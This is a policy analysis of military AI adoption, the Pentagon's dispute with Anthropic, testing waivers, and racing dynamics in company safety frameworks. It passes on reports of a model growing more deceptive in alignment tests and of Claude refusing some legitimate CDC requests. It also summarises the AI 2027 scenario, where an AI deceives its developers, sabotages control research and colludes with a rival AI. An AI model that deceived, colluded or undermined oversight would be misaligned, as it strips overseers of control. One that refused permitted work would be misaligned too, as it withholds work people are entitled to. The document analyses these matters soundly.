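The Pentagon also argued that the matter was too urgent to warn Anthropic and hear its reply before excluding it. In April the D.C. Circuit counted the meaning of "urgent" among the case's "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September the majority held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it. It added that any failure to give notice under the 2018 law was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its objections and Hegseth had rejected them. In its petition for rehearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic disputes that Hegseth could skip advance notice.

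Judge Lin, who was considering the other designation, found no urgency. Once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon also decided when to install a new version, so even if it feared future versions, there was plenty of time for a hearing.

Lin's view fits the facts better. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating with the company it had just called a threat. The country was at war, which is a good reason for judges to be cautious about interfering, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not have sent Anthropic a letter a week earlier. The after-the-fact hearing was also a weak review, because Anthropic had to persuade the same secretary who had already announced that his decision was final.

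### What the missile story assumes

Michael's question makes the same kind of assumptions as the ticking-bomb case: an attack is certainly under way, Claude would stop it, and nothing else would.

Warnings of attack can be false. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Even a small error rate matters when real attacks are very rare. A hypothetical automatic system that watched 500 harmless rocket launches a year and mistook 1 per cent of them for attacks would raise five false alarms a year, probably without a single real attack. Michael argues that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it happens in space, against "something that's trying to get you". He is right that shooting down the wrong object in space would usually do less harm than bombing the wrong building, but he assumes that the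 object is a missile.

The published accounts of the exchange include no test of whether Claude could help intercept a missile. It also isn't obvious why the job would need Claude, since automatic missile defences are much older than large language models. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Michael wants more than one supplier and has been signing up Anthropic's competitors, so the Pentagon should have other models to use in a future attack.

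The story also omits that Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military typed or block a forbidden use. An officer with missiles on the way could have used Claude at once and dealt with the legal dispute later, much as Steinhoff expects of a police officer facing a real ticking bomb.

The model might still have refused. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A refusal like that during an attack could be disastrous, so Michael's worry was reasonable. But changing the contract would not remove a tendency to refuse that came from training. Finding that tendency requires testing the model on realistic tasks beforehand, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers already did with each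 new version.

Answering yes to Michael's question would also commit Anthropic to very little. When a nuclear warhead is heading for a city, even a slight chance of stopping it could justify trying almost any system. That doesn't show that the same system should be used to hunt soldiers, much less for mass surveillance, which "all lawful uses" would also cover if it were legal. Scheppele's description of the ticking-bomb story as a wedge fits what happened next. Anthropic conceded an exception for the missile and then another for the drone swarm, and Michael took the growing list as a reason to have no limits.

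### Asking permission during an attack

The Pentagon's strongest reply is that commanders cannot ask a company for permission case by case. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Michael later gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. If Anthropic did propose a phone call, the objection is decisive. Nobody could find someone with authority, explain the situation and get an answer in that time, and an enemy might have cut the line.

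Michael's point about the next 20 years is also good. A contract that listed every permitted use would soon be out of date, and a commander might avoid a useful tool for fear of breaching the contract.

By the end of the talks, however, Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions other than its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. An unforeseen use was therefore allowed unless it fell into one of those two categories. Commanders would still have needed to know what counted as either, and a vague boundary could cause dangerous hesitation.

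A general rule could have settled much of this in advance. When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it exempted some supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and do not target people. These systems are very similar to another of Michael's examples, a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed on a similar exemption for destroying missiles and drones with nobody aboard. The missile example doesn't involve the harder cases, which are autonomous weapons that attack people.

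### Ninety seconds, and the years before

Anyone who can describe an emergency this precisely has time to prepare for it. Michael raised the missile example in connection with Golden Dome, a missile defence system that the United States had not yet built. Planning for an attack that might last minutes would take years. Even the negotiations, from the meeting on 4 December to the deadline on 27 February, lasted 85 days, far longer than outside evaluators of AI models usually get.

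A very short response time is a reason to review an AI system more. People with three weeks to respond can notice that the system is behaving strangely and switch it off, but people with 90 seconds may have to trust it completely, so they need to find its faults before the attack. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view of foreseeable emergencies in its 1999 judgment on interrogation.

The Pentagon could fairly answer that "all lawful uses" is also a rule agreed in advance, and a clearer one than Anthropic's. It would remove the need to call Anthropic during an attack. But permission to use a model in an attack doesn't show that the model will work, so the Pentagon would still have to test it for that job.

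Testing has limits too. Nobody can rehearse a full-scale missile attack, and an enemy may do something the testers never imagined. A supplier could also demand endless tests as a polite way of refusing. These are reasons to set a deadline for the review and to let a human override the system where time allows, but they do not justify delaying the tests until an attack is under way. The argument for acting without review is stronger in an unforeseen emergency.

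### Whether Claude was reliable enough

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. Anthropic's usage policy more generally banned "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Amodei said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

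The public evidence for his claim is mostly indirect. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. That result is alarming for a model used as an adviser, but it doesn't show how well a model would tell a soldier from a farmer.

Two of the judges who ruled for the Pentagon also doubted that Claude was predictable. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon remove Claude, but unpredictability is at least as good a reason not to let Claude fire weapons by itself.

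On the other side, Anthropic says its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the military used it to identify possible targets quickly in Iran. This suggests that Claude was useful, but identifying targets quickly doesn't mean identifying them accurately, and a person who checks a list of targets can catch mistakes that an autonomous weapon would act on.

A better objection is that Amodei's claim was too broad. Reliability depends on the task, and Anthropic was willing to allow Claude's use in missile defence even though it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. This is probably because a mistaken interception does less harm, and doing nothing about an incoming missile would be terrible. But that reasoning supports Michael's view that the military should allow more autonomy where the risk is lower.

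The two sides were closer on the facts than their language suggested. Michael said autonomous warfare would "someday" be real, and the Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. So Amodei was probably right about the models of February 2026, although nobody has published a direct test. His claim may not hold for later models, so a limit based on reliability should come with a date for testing again.

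### Who should decide

Whether Claude is reliable enough is a separate question from who should decide how the military uses it. Amodei could be right about the technology without having any authority over military operations, and the government's authority does not make a model more accurate. Hegseth mostly argued about authority, accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto over the armed forces. Amodei's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability, but he objected to mass surveillance largely because AI makes possible kinds of spying that existing law did not anticipate. That objection would still apply if the models performed better on tests.

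The government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight, because it answers to voters and sees intelligence that a company does not. Amodei agreed that the government should make military decisions. But that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the solution was to cancel the contract. That would have let the Pentagon choose its tools without controlling what Anthropic sold.

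The Pentagon objected that cancelling its own contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Judge Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to offer ways to deal with subcontractors. But the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

Neither answer addresses which uses of AI the law should forbid. Lawfare argued that Congress should set those rules, instead of leaving a defense secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. Henderson warned that, in the meantime, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk gives suppliers, who often know their models' faults best, a reason to keep quiet about them.

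## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy: waiving requirements in a continuing race

Emil Michael described to Amodei an imaginary missile that would land within minutes. About a month later, Michael's superior, Pete Hegseth, signed an order that treats military AI as an emergency lasting for years. In the six-page memorandum, dated 9 January 2026 and released three days later (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth tells the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and gives Michael the power to set aside many of the rules that might slow this down.

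### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth told Michael to establish a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. It could also refer obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. It also includes "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network).

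Some of these obstacles, such as redundant contracting forms, only take up time, but tests also show whether a system works. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon would now treat such barriers as "operational risks". A slow test can be a risk if it keeps a good system from troops. But a bad system is also a risk, and testing is the main way to discover one before a battle.

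The Board cannot waive the law that bars full production of a major weapon until operational testing is complete, but few statutes govern how the Pentagon must test a general-purpose AI model. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI come from a 2020 memorandum by an earlier defense secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Board therefore has the most power over the newest systems, on which Congress has had the least time to legislate.

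Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The developer has finished its own review by the time it releases a model, and 30 days is longer than outside evaluators usually get. That may be plenty for a tool that drafts letters. But the Pentagon can learn little from a model's public release about how well it identifies vehicles in drone footage, and military testing of such uses commonly takes months. The deadline also applies to every new release. If seven suppliers each released four models a year, testers would have 28 to examine, and would be working on more than two at a time on average.

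The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the strategy, must rank projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on the mission. Hegseth did not ask for a count of faults found or tests skipped. A project leader who spends an extra month on testing will look slow in these reports, even if the testing was worthwhile.

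### The evidence for the central claim

Hegseth says the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but officials also use it for agreement between offices. If Hegseth meant the second, he was making a fairly ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) take the sentence as a sign that the Pentagon will favour speed over guarding against dangers such as tampering with AI systems.

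On either reading, the memorandum offers no evidence for the claim. Hegseth cites no test results, no estimate of how fast any rival is moving, and no battle that American troops lost because they lacked a newer model. He says that AI models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and that the United States already leads its adversaries in putting AI to military use. The improvement suggests that faults are getting rarer, but it doesn't establish how rare they are. The American lead, if anything, makes a short delay less dangerous. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain some evidence.

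Hegseth is asking officials to accept one comparison of risks for every use of AI, but the answer should differ between uses. His seven priority projects range from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Michael's example of the benefits, reported by Fortune (2026), is a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Someone can correct a mistake in the draft before sending it. Saving 195 hours is a good reason to use AI for reports, but it is irrelevant to whether the same model should help choose targets.

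Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Delay does more harm in wartime, but so does failure, because soldiers' lives depend on their equipment. Before the Second World War, the US Navy did very little live testing of its Mark 14 torpedo, partly to save money. When war came, the torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode. Submarine crews had to fight with it for almost two years before the Navy fixed its main faults.

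### The case for the memorandum

The Pentagon's slowness is a real problem. Approving software for its networks took "months or years", according to Katie Arrington, its acting chief information officer (Waterman, 2025). At the current pace of AI development, a two-year wait could leave troops with a model several generations old. Under the previous administration, the Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, had already listed 13 internal barriers to innovation.

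The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) are critics of the strategy, but their *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* calls the removal of non-statutory barriers necessary and long overdue.

Hegseth also appeals to competition with rivals. In the speech, quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026), he contrasted the Pentagon's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race" and said troops should not have to fight with "yesterday's tools".

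Americans have died because of outdated equipment. In 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested more than a thousand armoured vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The request stalled, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not make the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority until 2007. In the meantime many troops rode in Humvees, which protected them much less. Hegseth could have cited this case. But once Gates made the vehicles a priority, the Pentagon bought them from several manufacturers and tested them while it was buying, so he did not have to choose between speed and testing.

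A defender of the memorandum could also say that it replaces one kind of test with another. Hegseth wants to give AI to troops and collect their feedback within days. Thousands of users may well find faults that a few testers would miss, provided that they can recognise them. Someone filling in a travel form probably can, but an officer who receives a list of targets with precise coordinates may not. Kane and Chaudhry warn that such fluent, specific advice encourages people to defer to the machine.

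They add that troops will stop using a system they have learned not to trust, so rushing the review could slow adoption. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for what it calls Responsible AI was likewise meant to speed up adoption by giving people reasons to trust the systems.

### An emergency with no last day

The ticking-bomb argument for torture lasts only until the bomb explodes or fails to explode. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and it is hard to say what would end it. He says that the United States is ahead and needs speed to extend its lead, but it would also need speed to catch up if it were behind. A treaty or the collapse of a rival might end the race, but he mentions neither.

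Officials are to act "as if" the country were at war, so the exception did not depend on the war with Iran that began soon afterwards, and it would still apply in peacetime. Luban objected to similar reasoning when people called a whole terrorist organisation a ticking bomb.

Without an end date, the emergency argument can no longer depend on the exception staying confined to one case. Hegseth's order covers every AI system the Pentagon may acquire, including ones not yet invented. An after-the-fact review also has no clear date, since officials can always say that the race is still on.

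A long race also weakens the claim that there is no time for review, because it leaves time to make review faster. Suppose a testing centre would cost $200 million and would shorten each review enough to avoid $10 million in delay. It would not be worth building for a single emergency, but it would pay for itself after 20 releases, which would take less than nine months at 28 releases a year. These figures are invented, but an investment in testing looks better the longer Hegseth expects the race to last.

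President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, issued on 5 June, partly recognises this (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to draft standard test methods, and calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that it directs no funding to making sure the systems are reliable.

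One objection from procurement law is that Hegseth's memorandum turns governance from a baseline into an exception that people have to negotiate for. Normally a project has to pass a test unless someone can justify skipping it. If officials regard the test as a blocker, the testers may have to justify keeping it instead. That takes time and expertise, and the Pentagon has been losing the staff who oversee its purchases.

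Hegseth's defenders can reasonably reply that the Pentagon's leaders may change rules the Pentagon wrote, and that a permanent policy does not need an end date. But if a rule is nearly always too slow, Hegseth could repeal or rewrite it openly. A waiver is better suited to a rule that is usually right but wrong in a particular case. If the Board waives the same rule month after month, either the rule is bad or the Board is too lenient, and outsiders would need to see its decisions to know which. Israel's State Comptroller made a similar complaint about the Shin Bet's managers.

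In its June memorandum, the White House set tighter limits on a different kind of waiver. It told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, but let them make exceptions. An exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Hegseth set no time limit on the Board's waivers, which can be used to skip tests of AI systems, and did not require a report on each one.

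### Waivers, staff and results since January

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the Board's waivers. The public therefore can't tell how many the Board has granted, whether they covered testing or only paperwork, or how long they last. The Pentagon is also exempt from the public inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies compile. Before the Board existed, though, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) did say that the department had no waivers to report from the risk-management practices the White House then required for AI.

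The Pentagon's operational testing office checks independently whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By September the number had risen to 45. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

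Hegseth made these cuts before he wrote the AI memorandum, but they affect how safely the Pentagon can carry it out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, and that the armed services would use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. Defense News notes that only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on that route were on the office's list in February 2026.

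Hegseth openly acknowledged the trade in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the Pentagon would accept more risk in its purchases so that troops face less danger. That can work if the main risk is wasting money, but an undetected fault goes into the field with the weapon and becomes an operational risk.

The office for Responsible AI is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and in April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. Much of this neglect also predates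 the memorandum. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

The seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations within six months, by early July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. One of the seven, the chatbot website GenAI.mil, was already running with Google's Gemini when Hegseth signed the memorandum. He announced in January that xAI's Grok would be added later that month. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, quotes an official who told her that the Pentagon was "moving at wartime speed", and reports that Grok was added on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

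By then, both had received security approval to handle sensitive unclassified data. The public accounts do not explain the seven-month delay, so it may have had nothing to do with testing. Either way, the power to waive requirements did not produce the speed Hegseth had promised.

The Pentagon moved faster in other areas, and in May it cleared seven companies to provide AI tools on classified networks (Defense One, *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks*, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models to match. AI also proved useful in the war with Iran, where the military used Claude to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025, so this success does not show that the Board was needed.

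Investigators do not seem to have publicly traced any failure to one of the Board's waivers. This is only mildly reassuring, since the waivers are not public and the Pentagon may not be watching closely for failures. GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. In three cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In four, they said none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Nine of the 10 had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. GAO cautions that these answers do not represent the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February.

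### What Congress has required

Only Congress can stop the Board from waiving a test, by writing the test into law. It took a first step in the defence act for fiscal 2026, passed shortly before Hegseth's memorandum. The act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Until then, models deployed under the 30-day rule won't have to pass such an assessment, and the Pentagon may replace them several times.

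Basumallik and colleagues point out another gap in the act, which counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with 200 users might escape the assessment, although its mistakes could be far more serious than those of a popular writing assistant. Congress also let the Pentagon decide what standard of performance a model must meet.

The bill for fiscal 2027 may go further. Basumallik and colleagues report that the drafts include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which could supply some of the missing information about failures. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Senate had not passed its own by mid-September.

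## AI companies and the rival who may release first

AI companies race each other, and they sometimes reason about it much as Hegseth does about the race with foreign adversaries. A careful company might argue that it should release a powerful model before completing a full safety review, because otherwise a less careful company will release one first and the public will get the more dangerous product.

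In this argument, the ticking bomb is a rival company's decision to release its AI. Unlike a bomb, a rival can react to what others expect, and it may be making the same argument about the first company. Both can then hurry because each expects the other to. A company can also lose customers by waiting, even when waiting does the public no harm, which gives its managers a private reason to find the argument convincing.

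The argument for rushing to beat a rival can still be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the first model of a new kind matters. The careful company's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a full review and a 20 per cent chance without one, and the rival's has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful company skips the review, it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30, or 21 per cent. If it does the review and still has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, the risk is 17.5 per cent, so waiting is better. If the review cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the risk is 25 per cent and the company should rush. The two options are equally risky when the chance of finishing first after a review is 36 per cent. But if the unreviewed model is as dangerous as the rival's, rushing can't reduce the risk.

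### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary framework that describes the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards those abilities require. A competitor clause in such a framework lets a company relax its requirements if a rival has not met them.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The framework already made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using the exception. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception, which applied if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent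 safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its share of the added risk would be small, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it concedes that "this situation has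 not yet arisen".

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay, depending on where its competitors stand. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match them. In a close race with a careless rival, where waiting would set Anthropic back most, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

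The exception began with a rogue state in 2023, was extended to any careless developer in 2024, and became part of the ordinary policy in 2026. That looks like precedent creep, although no one has reported that Anthropic ever used the exception before changing the text. The new policy does require more openness. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing itself with its rivals, it has to publish an analysis of the competition and of its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report.

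OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes it. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that once a rival has released such a system, the world is already more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of the harm.

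Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. But the clause is narrower than the argument for releasing first, because it applies only after a rival has released something. Its reasoning also fits some dangers better than others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one model, a second model with the same weakness may add little danger, whereas a second model that breaks into computers on its own causes additional break-ins.

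Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the latest version, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This wording is looser than either competitor's because it doesn't define how many others must fall short or by how much.

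| Company and text | What triggers a lower standard | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group, with board oversight | That it is making an adjustment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None needed, since the stricter industry standard is only a recommendation | Chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and the Trust if comparison with rivals is decisive | A risk report, with an analysis of competitors in that case |
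| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Internal safety councils | No specific notice |

All three approaches let the least careful serious competitor influence everyone else's standard. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but that minimum drops if the rival weakens its own.

OpenAI's text may change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because much of it no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

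### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

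A team gets 1 point for winning safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The result depends on what the teams know:

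- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (n × e − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s cannot exceed 1. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams or more enmity, and safer when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the average chance of disaster that these formulas give when μ is 2.

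| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowledge can make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. When everyone's position is public, a leader with a comfortable lead can be careful, but one with almost no lead chooses almost no safety. Publishing everyone's position can still be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when all positions are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own. In all of these examples, the risk is lowest when no team knows any position, including its own.

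This is compatible with the openness that safety frameworks ask for, because the dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead. Telling rivals about safeguards is different, and may reassure them that they can wait. The model also assumes that teams cannot make binding promises to each other. A law that required every team to meet the same standard would change their incentives, because no team could then gain speed by choosing less safety.

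Some of the assumptions are too harsh. One is that the first team wins everything, which has not been true of AI so far. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the early attention, yet Anthropic became one of the leading companies. A future model that could improve itself might give its owner a permanent lead, but an ordinary release seems unlikely to.

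### The vote in AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that centers on such a choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that does most of its research. Staff find inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and sabotaging work on controlling its successors. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent, a Chinese rival, about two months behind.

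"AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the committee continues with quick fixes, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and returns to an older, more transparent design, and humans survive.

The committee's dilemma resembles a ticking-bomb case because "AI 2027" fixes so many facts that real decision-makers would have to guess. In the scenario, the committee knows DeepCent's position to within weeks, DeepCent will not stop, and whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. If the lead might be anywhere between two months and a year, a short pause would look much less dangerous. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a wide range for such a decision.

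Whether to continue depends on how safe OpenBrain's AI would be compared with DeepCent's. In the ending where the committee carries on, both systems turn out to have goals of their own and make a deal with each other. Beating DeepCent therefore achieves nothing, just as rushing achieves nothing in the earlier example when both models are equally dangerous. Someone who voted to continue because "China must not win" would have been making the doubtful assumption that an American victory meant a safe AI.

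In the other ending, the US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies, which helps it stay ahead while it makes its AI safer. The dilemma leaves out this option. Real companies may not have it, but it shows that "race or lose" depends partly on what else a government is willing to do. "AI 2027" does not present its scenario as a defence of racing, and its first ending is a warning against it.

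### Tests cut short

Competition has shortened reviews. After ChatGPT's success, Google declared an internal emergency and released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready. She disputed this account and said Google had released Bard as a limited experiment.

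OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI added its competitor clause shortly after these reports. The company argued that automated tests had made its reviews more efficient. That may well be true of tests a computer can run, but it is less convincing for faults that people find through long use.

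None of these releases is known to have caused a disaster, but managers shortened reviews to meet launch dates when the worst they faced was losing attention or customers to a rival.

### The delays of 2026

In 2026, companies also held models back. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it slowed down in August after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking skill. According to Constantin, the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models much more closely, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported Astra's release about a month after the pause.

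OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its alignment test results. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had become more deceptive. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success at tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

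Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision.

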